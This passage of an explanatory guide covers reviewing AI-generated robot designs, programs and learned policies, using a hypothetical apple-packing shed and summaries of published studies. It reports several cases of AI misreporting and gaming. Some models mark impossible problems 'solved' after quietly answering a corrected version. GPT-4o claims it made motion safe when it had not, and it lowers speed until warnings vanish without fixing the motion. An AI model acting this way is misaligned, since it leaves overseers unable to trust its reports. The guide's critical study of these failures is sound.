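The winner also depends on the weights. In the set of 16, the most popular choice with both displays was a symmetrical drone with six propellers. It costs $806 against the winner's $1,584, hovers 82% as long and lifts 64% as much. Maximum and effective lift are nearly the same quantity, so counting both gives lift extra weight. Recalculating from the published figures with lift counted once and cost weighted double puts the six-propeller drone first. The study counts this choice as wrong, though it would be sensible for a buyer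 on a tight budget.

The evidence that longer lists cause worse choices is weaker than it appears from the table, because each set size had a different job and different drones. In the set of two, the best drone was better on all four scored measures, but in the set of eight, the best drone cost $995 and a $623 drone hovered two seconds longer. That made the choice harder regardless of how many other drones were shown. Xu and colleagues say they did not set out to test the number of options, and they recommend a separate study.

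### When human guidance helps the search

People can also influence a search while it is running, and software can influence how people search. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave some teams an AI assistant and abruptly changed the problem partway through. The teams were designing truss bridges, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*. The assistant improved the early results of low-performing teams, but it made high-performing teams worse both before and after the change.

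Why the strong teams did worse is unclear. The highlights of *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* mention lower mental demand and an "illusion of success", whereas Carnegie Mellon's summary mentions cognitive overload. Lower demand would suggest that people stopped thinking hard enough, and overload that they had too much to think about, which would call for opposite remedies. Singh (2021), in *When faced with increasing complexity*, found that people designing drones alone explored more widely with AI assistance, while those without it put more effort into adjusting parameters.

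In a later experiment, people helped the software instead. In *EvoRobogami*, Huang, Howard and colleagues (2022) asked 13 students with some robot design experience to create legged robots for three simulated terrains. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters existing designs, then ran for 2,000 rounds. It started from either 30 random robots or 25 of the best student designs plus five random ones. A robot's score was the distance it walked forward minus half its sideways drift.

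| Terrain | Students' designs | Search from random robots | Search from mostly student designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 7.40 | 6.50 | 8.09 |
| Regular bumps | 5.99 | 5.79 | 6.25 |
| Lopsided valley | 1.24 | 6.52 | 5.83 |

These are average scores, with the search results taken at the end. Student designs raised scores on the first two terrains but lowered them in the valley, where one wall is vertical and the other slopes, so a good robot may need to be asymmetrical. These averages contradict one of Huang and colleagues' conclusions, that human designs helped in all cases. On flat ground, starting from 30 student designs also gave a lower average than starting from a set that included five random robots.

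The students' scores of 7.40 on flat ground and 1.24 in the valley suggest that a team could do an easy check by simulating its own ideas before giving them to a generator. If the ideas score badly, the team probably doesn't understand the problem well enough to guide the search, and random starting points are safer. Thirteen students and three terrains are too few to set a threshold, but Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern for people working with AI in general.

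### How many designs to show, and in what form

If the generator gives the packing shed 200 grippers, software should first remove every gripper that breaks a written limit, and then every gripper that another one beats on all the measures the team cares about. Neither step requires weighing one goal against another. Ranking the remaining grippers does require weights, such as how much extra motor cost is worth paying for one more apple per minute. If the team can agree on those numbers and trusts the simulated figures, software should do the ranking, since it will apply the weights more consistently than a person reading a table. If the team can't agree, naming a single "best" gripper would only hide the disagreement.

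A language model can also choose among designs. In *Lang2Morph* (2025), one evaluates rendered images of robot hands for task suitability and correct size, then selects a hand and suggests refinements. The shed should compare such choices with a few trial prints before relying on them, because people in Xu and colleagues' study judged simulated performance poorly from pictures.

Three to five grippers is a reasonable number to show a person at a time. This judgement rests partly on memory research cited by Xu and colleagues, which suggests that people can hold about four visual objects in mind. The grippers should also differ from one another, because four nearly identical two-finger designs amount to one option. The team could show the cheapest, the gentlest and the fastest, plus a high-scoring design with an unusual shape.

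Xu and colleagues suggest showing designers the numbers before the pictures. The designer should write down a choice after seeing the numbers, then look at the pictures and record the reason for any change. "Water will collect in the palm" is a good reason, and the team can check it with a hose and add it to the constraints for the next batch. "It looks lopsided" may justify spending a few dollars on a trial print, but it isn't enough to reject a gripper that scores well.

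## Checking a generated robot body before it is built

The packing shed's designer has picked a gripper from a few numbers and a picture, which don't show whether anyone can assemble it. A generated body can look like what was requested and still have two parts in the same space, a screw that no screwdriver can reach, or a motor too weak for its load. Software can find most of these faults in the design files, but it can't check a requirement that nobody wrote down, so a design can pass every listed test and still not work.

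### Twenty-three checks on four gorillas

Before printing their gorilla, Li and colleagues compared four generated versions using 23 automatic checks. GPT-6 Astra and three other OpenAI models each designed one version from the same inputs.

Ten checks cover design and assembly. Some test the files to see whether each part is a closed solid, the exported shape keeps its volume, the parts list is complete, and each part fits in the printer. Others test whether the mounting holes match the motors, the gaps allow for printing errors, and a screwdriver can reach every screw, and whether any parts overlap when the robot stands still.

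Six checks cover mechanical strength and margins. They estimate the stress in thin sections, test whether the structure can withstand a landing or an emergency stop, and compare the masses in the CAD and simulation models. They also cover screw lengths, cable bends, and how close each joint comes to the end of its travel.

The last seven cover motion. The simulated gorilla has to swing forward on its palms and wave a hand. Software tests whether it completes both tasks, whether its parts collide, how closely it follows the planned motion, and whether its motors are strong enough.

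| Checks passed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and assembly | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mechanical strength and margins | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Motion and tasks | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Total | 15 of 23 | 5 of 23 | 6 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

All four designs passed the checks on exported volume, parts list, printer size and the basic joint model, but the weaker ones had obvious collisions. In Sol's design, the forearm ran through the rear leg, and in Terra's, a side plate ran through the elbow motor.

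All four designs, including Astra's, failed the same eight checks: printing tolerance, tool access, screw fit, overlap at rest, load-path strength, cable routing, accuracy in following the motion, and clearance throughout the motion. Most of these checks depend on how parts meet, so a reviewer who inspects each part separately would miss those failures.

Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, because the limits are strict. For the gorilla's 2 mm screws, a hole of diameter $d_h$ and a screw of diameter $d_s$ (both in millimetres) must satisfy

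$$\frac{d_h - 0.2 - d_s - 0.05}{2} - 0.2 - 0.1 > 0.$$

The screw-hole test allows for a hole that prints 0.2 mm too small and 0.2 mm out of place, a screw 0.05 mm too thick, and an assembly error of 0.1 mm, all at once. The hole must therefore be wider than 2.85 mm, while an ordinary clearance hole for this screw is about 2.4 mm. The test for clearance during motion allows for a joint that misses its target by 5°, which moves a point 100 mm away by 8.7 mm. A design that fails either test may still work when built, unlike one in which two parts overlap at rest. Both are reported as "fail", so a reviewer needs to see the measured gap as well as the verdict.

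The study has only one design per model, so we can't tell how often each model would do this well. GPT-6 Astra also ran the check programs on all four designs, including its own. The programs calculate results from measurements, which leaves less room for favouritism than an opinion would, but someone should repeat a few of the checks independently. Li and colleagues give no score for the gorilla after their hand corrections, so the fact that the robot walked doesn't show that a design passing 15 of 23 checks is good enough.

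### A full score and a loose gear

In a study at Zhejiang University, *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of CAD work. In one test, the model designed 12 objects, including an engine block, a bench vise and two grippers, from written descriptions. The researchers checked each design against a list of requirements drawn from its description. All 12 met every requirement, and 11 consisted entirely of valid solids.

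One gripper, with two jaws driven by gears and linkages, received a full score although nothing secured its pinion, the small gear that drives the others. The list for the gripper covered dimensions, part counts and positions. It did not include a requirement that the pinion stay in place, presumably because any engineer would take that for granted. An impeller also received a full score despite a gap between its main blades and the hub. Other errors in the text tests included parts that did nothing.

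Three general questions work better than adding "secure the pinion" to the list, since the next design may have a loose spring instead. A reviewer can ask of every part what holds it in place, what it moves or supports, and what would happen without it. The first question would expose the loose pinion, the second the detached blades, and the third the useless parts. Answering them takes some patience but little engineering knowledge.

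GPT-6 Astra had more difficulty with assemblies, where it had to reproduce several parts from engineering drawings. In three such cases, the parts of a sliding fixture for milling fit together, but a vise had overlapping parts and a six-cylinder engine lacked holes needed to connect its pipes. The model also read an upside-down 6 on the engine drawing as a 9 and made a bolt head 9 mm thick. *ASSEMCAD* (2026) reports a similar weakness in leading general-purpose models. The CAD programs they write from text usually run, but many fail to preserve the intended assembly.

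A correct body can also break when someone edits it. Zou and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to rebuild 11 existing shapes as editable models, in which changing one dimension should update everything that depends on it. Only six of the models were valid solids. The researchers made ten changes to each of these, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. In one failed edit, making a housing deeper filled in its holes. Four of the 11 models were valid and handled all ten changes.

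Results also varied in ways that task difficulty doesn't explain. GPT-6 Astra left some holes out of a simple bracket when it had the complete drawing, but included them all when the researchers removed most of the dimensions. Having less information is unlikely to have helped, so the difference was probably due partly to chance. One gripper without errors is therefore weak evidence that the next one from the same prompt will also be correct.

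### Sending the faults back to the generator

A generator can often improve its own work by using the results of checks. In the text tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged four rounds of revision, adding missing features and moving misplaced parts. However, Zou and colleagues found that errors sometimes grew from one round to the next, because fixing one feature disturbed another. Software should therefore repeat every check after each revision, including those the previous version passed.

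Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, built a system called AID-SR around this kind of feedback. It designs soft robots whose flexible bodies bend when motors pull on internal cables, called tendons. One language-model agent proposes a concept and another writes the simulation file. The design then passes through four layers of feedback:

1. A simulator loads the robot, runs each motor, and looks for symptoms such as frozen sensor readings, rapid shaking or parts that hit each other.
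2. Another agent places the robot in its surroundings, and the simulator tests it again.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the whole design and either passes it or lists what to change.
4. A person can approve the design or comment in plain language, for example by asking for the removal of an unnecessary finger.

The first three layers can return a design with a description of the specific problem, and the system allows up to eight rounds. The fourth layer is optional, and Chen and colleagues left it out of their main experiment, which covered 14 tasks with 15 designs each. In that experiment, 96.2% of the designs were valid, meaning they ran in simulation without failing and were plausible robots of the right type. Almost none of the complete simulations that GPT-5 wrote in one attempt loaded and stayed stable.

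Only 26.7% of the robots could do their task after training (the 14 rates listed in the paper average 27.6%). On the four grasping tasks, success ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%. Some failures may have come from the training, which was basic and identical for every body. But the generator received feedback only on whether a robot was physically sound and its design plausible, not on how well it performed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

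They also removed layers one at a time on two tasks, pressing a button and crossing flat ground. Without the physical tests, no designs were valid. Without the judge, success fell from 70.7% to 60% on the button and from 53.3% to 33.3% on the ground. Adding a person's comments raised success to 76% on the button and 60% on the ground. This is weak evidence that the comments helped, because they came with an extra round of generation and no comparison group had the extra round alone. If the flat-ground batch had 15 designs, as in the main experiment, the improvement on that task is one robot.

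The simulator also allowed bodies that nobody could build. Its tendons could pass straight through other parts of the robot, and its motors could be extremely powerful without becoming large, heavy or hot. Chen and colleagues built three of the better designs, all for grasping or catching, and they worked, but all three had large bases with room for real motors. Generating more designs would not reveal these errors, because every design would run in the same simulator.

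### Replacing the reviewer with a trial assembly

An earlier system checked for problems a simulator could miss by building the design and seeing whether it stood up. In *Blox-Net* (Goldberg, Kondap and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4o designed objects such as a giraffe or a sofa from 3D-printed blocks, and a robot arm then assembled them. A simulator dropped each block into place and reported any that moved, so that GPT-4o could correct the design.

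A second program then looked for blocks that were too close together or likely to fall if the arm placed them slightly off target. It tried 80 positions within 15 mm of each such block's planned place and moved the block to the average of the positions that worked. The arm tried to build five designs ten times each, with and without this adjustment, and completed 28% of the attempts without it and 96% with it. A design that is stable exactly as planned can still fail often when built, so a simulation should also test versions with small errors.

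The paper overstates its result when it describes the process from word to assembly as having no human intervention. In a separate test of six designs, people repositioned between 7% and 34% of the blocks while the system reset itself between attempts, although nobody intervened during assembly. GPT-4o was also used to test whether designs resembled their intended objects, such as a giraffe, and it picked the right label out of five for 63.5% of 200 designs. This isn't an independent check, because GPT-4o had created the designs.

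Trial assembly could replace a reviewer for checking stability because the blocks were rigid, a collapse was easy to see, and trying again took almost no effort. The shed's printed fingers nearly meet those conditions, but its motor doesn't, because the wrong motor may seem fine for weeks before it burns out.

### Solved, with a note in the text

A design can also depend on an impossible request. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid problem and a copy made impossible by changing one fact. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up but can't pull down. The left end must lift by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed copy a gauge there shows it moving down by 2.84 mm. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

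GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three recent Anthropic models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) together failed to reject 12 out of 90. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected problem, and reported the original as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would have noticed this, but software that read only the status would have accepted every one. In five cases, the correction appeared in the prose but not in the structured answer.

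Yang and Wang later gave four Anthropic models the option to mark a problem "flawed" and to name and explain the defect. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 12 and 9 with the original format. But three of the four models solved fewer of the valid problems. Opus 4.8 solved 19, down from 24, and rejected two valid problems it had accepted before. A team that adds such an option should test it on valid requests as well as impossible ones.

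The exact rates may not carry over to robot design. Eight of the 12 misses came from the beam problems, the models worked from text without tools, and AI raters, not engineers, judged whether each reply mentioned the flaw. A single test of a model also may not be typical, since Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in earlier runs but only 12 in a later one.

For the shed, a practical response is to make the generator list every requirement it changed, every assumption it added, and every pair of requirements it couldn't satisfy together. The designer should read that list before the summary. A designer who read "Requirements met, assuming dry foam" would know to redo the grip calculation for wet foam.

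### Reviewing the gripper in order

The order of review matters because later results depend on earlier ones. A strength calculation means little if the part isn't a closed solid, and simulating a gripper's motion smoothly is of little use if nobody can assemble the gripper. The early steps are also the easiest to automate.

| Step | Evidence the reviewer should see | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
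| Validity | A result for every part in the current file version, before and after a test edit | Software |
| Fit and assembly | The smallest gap at each joint; the assembly order and tool paths; what holds each part | Software for gaps, the designer for the rest |
| Loads and motor | Every assumed load, friction value and material strength, with the worst-case margin | An engineer, with friction measured at the shed |
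| Motion | The closest approach between parts over the full travel, with position errors included | Software, with the designer looking at the closest points |
| Remaining questions | Printed fingers, wet apples and the generator's list of assumptions | The designer and the packers |

Suppose the chosen gripper has two fingers that slide on rails. A motor turns a pinion with a radius of 8 mm between two toothed bars, and each bar moves one finger.

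Software checks that the solids are valid. The designer should choose the test edit, because it should be a change the shed might make, such as lengthening the fingers by 15 mm. If the edit makes a screw hole disappear, the design isn't ready, even though the original version passed.

**Fit and assembly.** Under the strict tolerance rule that Li and colleagues used, a 3 mm screw would need a hole wider than 3.85 mm, but workshops commonly use about 3.4 mm. Someone at the shed can test the fit by printing one finger and its mount overnight and trying a screw. The designer then asks the three questions about every part. If the drawing shows the pinion on the motor shaft with no screw, clip or flat side to hold it, the designer sends the gripper back to the generator, whatever its score.

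**Loads and motor.** A gripper that can hold a still apple may drop it when the arm stops suddenly. Suppose the arm carries a 300 g apple at 1 m/s and stops within 0.1 seconds, the time Li and colleagues assumed for an emergency stop. The stop adds a sideways force of about 3 newtons to the apple's weight of 2.9 newtons, and together they make 4.2 newtons. If the pads resist both forces by friction alone, with the earlier coefficient of 0.15 for wet foam, each finger must press with

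$$N = \frac{4.2}{2 \times 0.15} = 14 \text{ newtons}.$$

The required force exceeds the 10-newton limit, so the plain two-finger gripper can't meet the request in wet conditions at that speed. Adding a small lip under the apple to carry its weight reduces the required force to 10 newtons, which leaves no margin. Halving the speed as well lowers it to 5 newtons.

The motor must then supply $2 \times 5 \times 0.008 = 0.08$ newton-metres, not counting friction in the rails. Li and colleagues limited the gorilla's motors to 0.1 newton-metres, so a similar motor would have little torque to spare. An engineer should decide whether it could run for six hours without overheating.

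The direction of printing matters too, because printed plastic splits more easily between its layers. For example, pressing with 5 newtons on the tip of a finger 80 mm long, 10 mm wide and 15 mm deep produces a stress of about 1.1 megapascals at its root. Li and colleagues doubled calculated stresses to allow for corners, then tripled them as a safety margin, which would bring this stress to 6.4 megapascals. They allowed 8 megapascals in solid material but only 4 across the layers, so the finger would pass if printed flat and fail if printed upright. The reviewer therefore needs to see the printing direction alongside the strength result. *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark for designs with several parts, likewise warns that a design with the right structure and joints may still be unable to carry its load.

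**Motion.** Software should simulate the gripper opening and closing fully, with 60 mm and 90 mm apples, and report where parts come closest. It should repeat the test with each apple a few millimetres off centre, as Goldberg and colleagues did with their blocks. If the wrist angle is off by half a degree, a fingertip 150 mm from the wrist moves 1.3 mm, so a 1 mm gap between the finger and the conveyor rail isn't enough. The model should include the motor cable, which can catch on a toothed bar even when the rigid parts clear each other.

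The packers should handle the printed fingers, soak the foam, and pick up apples by hand with the fingers. They may notice that the new lip catches stems, that juice collects between the teeth of the bars, or that someone clearing a jam could trap a finger there. Each problem they find becomes a written requirement for the next version.

The load calculation also leaves the owner with a choice. The owner can run the arm at half speed and sort fewer apples per hour, ask for cupped fingers that hold the fruit by shape but may be harder to clean, or dry the apples before they reach the arm. Software can estimate the drawbacks of each option, but more checking can't settle which ones to accept, so the owner has to decide before anyone orders the motor.

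## Checking a generated program or learned behaviour before the robot runs it

Suppose the packing shed's gripper now has a lip under the apple, and the owner has decided to run the arm at 0.5 m/s, half the speed first planned. The generative system has also written the program that moves the arm. A designer can read that program line by line, but many important faults depend on where the arm, the apples and the conveyor are when a line runs. A learned policy can't be read this way, so people have to judge it by the reward used to train it and by what it does.

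### Four kinds of faulty program

In *RoboInspector*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write programs for a simulated robot arm, with tasks ranging from gripping an object to opening a wine bottle. They ran each combination of model, task and instruction 50 times and sorted the failures into four kinds. The last column below sums their published counts for DeepSeek-V3, which failed 251 of 1,050 trials and tied with GPT-4 for the fewest failures in the main experiment.

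| Fault | What goes wrong | Example | DeepSeek-V3's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | The output isn't a program that can run | Explanations mixed in with the code | 32 |
| Disorder | The steps come in the wrong order | The gripper opens before it reaches the bin | 26 |
| Infeasible | The arm can't carry out the step | The target is out of reach | 69 |
| Bad pose | The gripper arrives at the wrong angle | It knocks the bottle instead of gripping the cap | 124 |

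Reading the code works reasonably well for the first two kinds. Stray text stops the program from running, so software finds it immediately, and a person who knows the job can see that a gripper opens too early. But the other two kinds made up 77% of DeepSeek-V3's failures, and they are very hard to spot by reading. For example, a reader would need to know the arm's reach to see that a command to move 600 mm works but one to move 900 mm doesn't.

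In many infeasible cases, the camera detected an object that the arm couldn't reach, and no software compared the object's position with the arm's limits. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) found in *Unreliable in Practice?* that generated code for ordinary software often lacks basic input checks too. Bad poses occurred because the motion planner treated the gripper and the bottle as single points, so it could bring the gripper to the cap without accounting for its angle.

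More detailed instructions helped with some faults. Success at putting rubbish in a bin averaged 50% when the instruction named only the object and the action, 59% when it added the purpose, and 69% when it also added limits such as the space the arm could use. Part of the gain from adding limits may come from the scoring, because a program that reported an object as out of reach was then counted as a success. For the wine bottle, the most detailed instructions raised success only from 14% to 27%.

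All eight models are older than those a team would use now, so current models probably fail less often. Almost all the failures of the weakest model, Qwen-turbo, were nonsense, which the strongest models seldom produced. If newer models continue that pattern, a reader won't be able to see most of the remaining faults.

Ying and colleagues also sent failed programs back to the models with a description of the fault, which raised success by up to 35%. A person had to save each failed program by hand.

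### What the simulator found and what the text showed

Zhou and colleagues discovered that the suction cup couldn't release a taller box only when they simulated a RAPID program. Two more faults appeared in their second test, where the system had to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid, first with boxes 100 mm tall and then with 200 mm boxes on a different pallet.

The first program for the short boxes worked. For the tall boxes, the first two programs failed because some target positions were beyond the arm's reach. The third placed six boxes correctly and then stopped with a wrist joint out of range. The arm had been returning to a stored home position in which that joint was already turned by about 112 degrees. The version that placed all 14 boxes straightened the joint before returning there.

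The third program would have passed a test with one box, or even six. The simulation should therefore run through several full trays in a row without restarting the program, because a fault can build up from one apple to the next.

People have to prepare the simulated cell and confirm the results. They also have to keep track of corrections, because the system doesn't save them between sessions. Somebody at the shed would have to add "straighten the wrist before going home" to the written requirements, or the next program might repeat the fault. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test the connection to a safety controller, the separate device that stops a robot when, for example, someone opens a gate.

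Checking the program's text first is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. When a language model wrote five RAPID programs without access to ABB's manual, all five had a complete structure, but only one passed a check of its content. Typical faults included instructions that don't exist in RAPID.

A second RAPID study relied entirely on such checks. For *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) worked with AKE Technologies, which builds production systems. They had the language model Llama 3.1 70B edit 1,720 short movement routines in three ways, with ten attempts at each edit. A rule-based program then compared every result with the original and with the company's coding rules.

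| Edit | At least one of ten attempts correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| Change one setting, such as the speed | 99.4% | 74.1% |
| Add a stop at a set distance from a position | 92.0% | 39.9% |
| Reverse the movement | 83.7% | 52.9% |

The middle column, which Fares and Herbold call accuracy, is useful only to a team whose checker can pick out the correct attempt. A team that accepts the first result should expect to do worse.

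Text checks can also find faults that a simulation would miss. When a position had a long name, the model sometimes changed other settings, often the speed, to match that name. The altered program might run in a simulator without errors, but comparing it with the original shows the change immediately.

However, a checker finds only the errors its rules cover. The rules listed for the second edit test whether the new stop exists, uses the right function and starts from the right position, but none tests its distance. In the paper's example, the request specifies a distance of 200 but the output has 100. This is probably a mistake in preparing the example, but the output would pass every listed rule.

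AKE's developers still had to decide what to change in each routine, and they doubted that automating such simple edits would save much time. Fares and Herbold conclude that only the simplest edits may be suitable for full automation, and that developers need to check the rest. They didn't run any of the edited routines in a simulator, so some of those judged correct might still cause a collision.

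### Five checks on the motion

*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) gives people without robotics training a set of checks on how the robot moves. The user describes a task, and GPT-4o writes a program from ready-made commands such as "move to" and "open gripper". The software simulates the program and records the arm's joint angles, the positions of its links, and the time of each reading. Five checks then run on that record, and each returns "OK", "warning" or "error".

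| Check | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Space | The arm sweeps through more than half of its allowed space | It leaves that space |
| Collision | The gripper comes close to an object | The gripper overlaps an object |
| Joint speed | Part of the arm exceeds the recommended speed | It exceeds the robot's maximum speed |
| Gripper direction | The gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point | The same, but faster or more directly |
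| Pinch points | Two links come close enough to be a possible hazard | They come close enough to trap a hand |

The joint-speed check works as follows:

1. It starts with the result "OK" and takes two neighbouring readings from the record.
2. It calculates the position of a point on each link at both times.
3. It divides the distance the point moved by the time between the readings, $v = \lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert / \Delta t$.
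4. If $v$ is above the robot's maximum, it returns "error" and stops.
5. If $v$ is above only the recommended speed, it changes the result to "warning" and continues.
6. After the last pair of readings, it returns the result.

For example, if a point on the gripper moves 12 mm in a hundredth of a second, its speed is 1.2 m/s. The recommended limit in the paper's example is 1 m/s, so the check returns a warning. Despite its name, the check measures how fast points on the arm travel, not how fast the joints turn, so a wrist joint can spin quickly without a warning if the measured point is close to its axis.

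A user who sees a warning can press a "Fix" button, which sends the warning and a suggested remedy to GPT-4o. GPT-4o revises the program, and the user can inspect the new version and run it again.

Kim and colleagues first tested whether the separate checks were necessary or whether they could just put the same rules in the prompt and ask GPT-4o to review its own program. They scored each program out of ten, giving each check two points for "OK", one for a warning and none for an error.

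| Task | Rules in the prompt | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 |
| Sorting | 8 | 8 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 6.3 | 7.7 |

With the rules in the prompt, GPT-4o often wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety when the motion was still unsafe. It reported that the program was finished after two or three attempts and stopped, while the method with separate checks used all five attempts allowed, so the extra attempts may explain some of the difference in scores. The averages also use only one score per task and method, and the two methods tied on sorting. Neither method reliably removed pinch points.

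The main study had 18 participants, aged 19 to 68, recruited through a university mailing list. Half could use the checks and the Fix button, and half had the same software without them. Everyone had ten minutes for each task.

| Task | With checks | Without checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 0.026 |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.221 |

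The difference on the breakfast task isn't statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.10 to 4.44 points. The first two results are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A common correction for three comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and neither result would meet it.

More seriously, the scores come from the same five checks that the assisted group could see and respond to, so it's unsurprising that this group ended up with fewer warnings. The scores also don't measure whether the robot did its job. A program that never moved the arm would probably score at least eight out of ten. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the checks with the judgement of robotics experts, and a problem with the gripper prevented participants from fully seeing the physical robot do the tasks.

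The interviews suggest how people might use such a button at work. One participant said, "I didn't really analyze it or take it in", and planned to press the button again if the program failed. Another found that a fix left the arm stuck avoiding an object it should have moved above. GPT-4o also tended to lower the speed until the warnings disappeared instead of finding a better movement.

At the shed, the checks would be a good way to find problems the designer can't see in the code. But the designer should predict what a fix will change before pressing the button, then check in the simulator that the apples still reach their trays.

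### Reviewing a behaviour that nobody can read

If the shed used a trained policy instead of a program, the designer could review the policy's reward function, recordings of its trials, and the cases where it failed. A person can check only the reward function before training.

Suppose the reward is one point for every apple placed correctly, minus $w$ points for every bruise. A fast policy that places 20 apples a minute and bruises six scores $20 - 6w$. A gentle one that places 15 and bruises none scores 15. Training therefore favours the fast policy unless

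$$20 - 6w < 15, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > 0.83.$$

A designer who sees $w = 0.5$ in the formula can predict that training may lead to bruised fruit. But the designer can't tell from the formula whether the simulator counts bruises correctly, and some qualities are hard to write as a formula.

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) ask people to judge the resulting behaviour instead. GPT-4 writes several reward functions, and software trains a policy on each. People then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips, choose the better clip in each pair, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. Their choices become Elo ratings, as in chess, where beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. GPT-4 then uses the ticked feedback to change or combine the better reward functions, and the cycle repeats.

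Hazra and colleagues report that the resulting policies outperformed those from earlier methods in simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. The final reward function is ordinary code, so a person can read it. But the ratings only rank the policies against one another. A policy could win every comparison at the shed and still bruise a tenth of the apples, so reviewers also need to be able to reject both clips.

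Later systems have collected human judgements in other ways. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people rated and commented on short videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, making gestures generated by GPT-4.1. The researchers averaged the ratings, had a language model combine the comments into one description, and used the results to improve the next round. Pooling responses this way suits gestures, where tastes differ, but at the shed it could obscure the comment of the one packer who noticed a snapped stem.

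*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) uses readable policies in assistive robots for people with paralysis. A language model turns users' comments into a decision tree, a series of simple questions that determine what the robot does. Users review the tree made from their own feedback. In a separate clinical safety check, 90% of the ratings agreed to within one point on a five-point scale, but this measures only agreement between raters, who could all have missed the same hazard.

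A recorded clip has to be long enough to show the behaviour being judged. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found clips of 50 simulation steps too short to judge and used clips of up to 200. At the shed, every clip should show a complete movement from conveyor to tray.

Reviewers are less likely to favour the newest system if they don't know which system produced each clip. Li and colleagues hid this information when they asked people to rate 76 videos of simulated policies, and they used the same camera view for all four methods on each task. Their five-point scale combined task completion and smoothness. Reviewers at the shed should rate these separately, because a smooth movement can still bruise an apple.

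*RobotArena ∞* (2025) required reviewers to describe what each robot did before choosing the better one, and to answer at least eight of ten practice comparisons correctly. Someone guessing between two answers would pass the practice comparisons about one time in 18.

Watching random clips is a poor way to find rare failures. If a policy drops 2% of apples, ten random clips will show no drops 82% of the time ($0.98^{10} = 0.82$). Software should instead sort the recordings by the hardest squeeze, the smallest gap to the conveyor and the longest delay, and show the designer the ten worst recordings on each measure.

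Retraining creates another problem, because people tend to assume that their feedback helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with a simple game in which a simulated agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves in five rounds. After each round, the software selected the trained policy that best matched their corrections. This policy could be better or worse than the previous one.

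Some participants received only a notice of the update. Others saw the old and new policies side by side on the same board, on a random board, or on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The last method significantly improved people's ability to tell whether an update had helped and reduced their bias towards assuming improvement.

The software could find that board because the game had a known scoring rule. At the shed, the designer could run the old and new policies on the same 200 simulated apples and watch the runs where the grip force or path differed most. These cases may be unusual, so the designer also needs the totals for all 200 before deciding which policy to keep.

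### A robot dog and a table less than five metres away

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, randomly divided eight of its staff who weren't robotics experts into two teams. Each team had to program a physical robot dog to fetch a beach ball, but only one could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

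The team with Claude also wrote roughly nine times as much code, some of which was arguably a distraction. Participants on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the robot's software. If they were right, Claude helped people produce programs faster than they learned to judge them. One trial with two teams of Anthropic employees is weak evidence, but it fits the concern about lost skills.

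The team with Claude told its robot to walk at 1 m/s for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Anthropic attributes the mistake to the team members' arithmetic rather than to Claude. The command was valid, so reading it could have revealed the danger only to someone who also knew the distance to the table. A first run at 0.2 m/s for the same five seconds would have moved the robot one metre.

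The team also trained its software to recognise a green ball. This worked in testing, but at first the robot couldn't find the ball on green artificial grass. So the shed should test its camera with the actual apples and trays, in evening light as well as at noon.

In a second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the programming tasks without human help. It took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both earlier teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. It still couldn't control the robot precisely enough to bring the ball back.

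A researcher connected the laptop, entered the prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. Claude wrote 1,045 lines of code, and the five tasks it completed took about 12 minutes. If all the code came from those tasks, the researcher would have had to read more than 80 lines a minute to check it as it appeared. Ilie and colleagues don't report how closely the researcher read it. At that speed, approving commands can't be the main safeguard, so a team needs tests that don't depend on someone reading every line.

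### Releasing the sorting program in four stages

Staff at the shed can release the arm's program in four stages, starting with the cheapest and safest test. The limits below are illustrative and don't replace guards around the arm or an assessment of the whole workplace.

| Stage | What the team does | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
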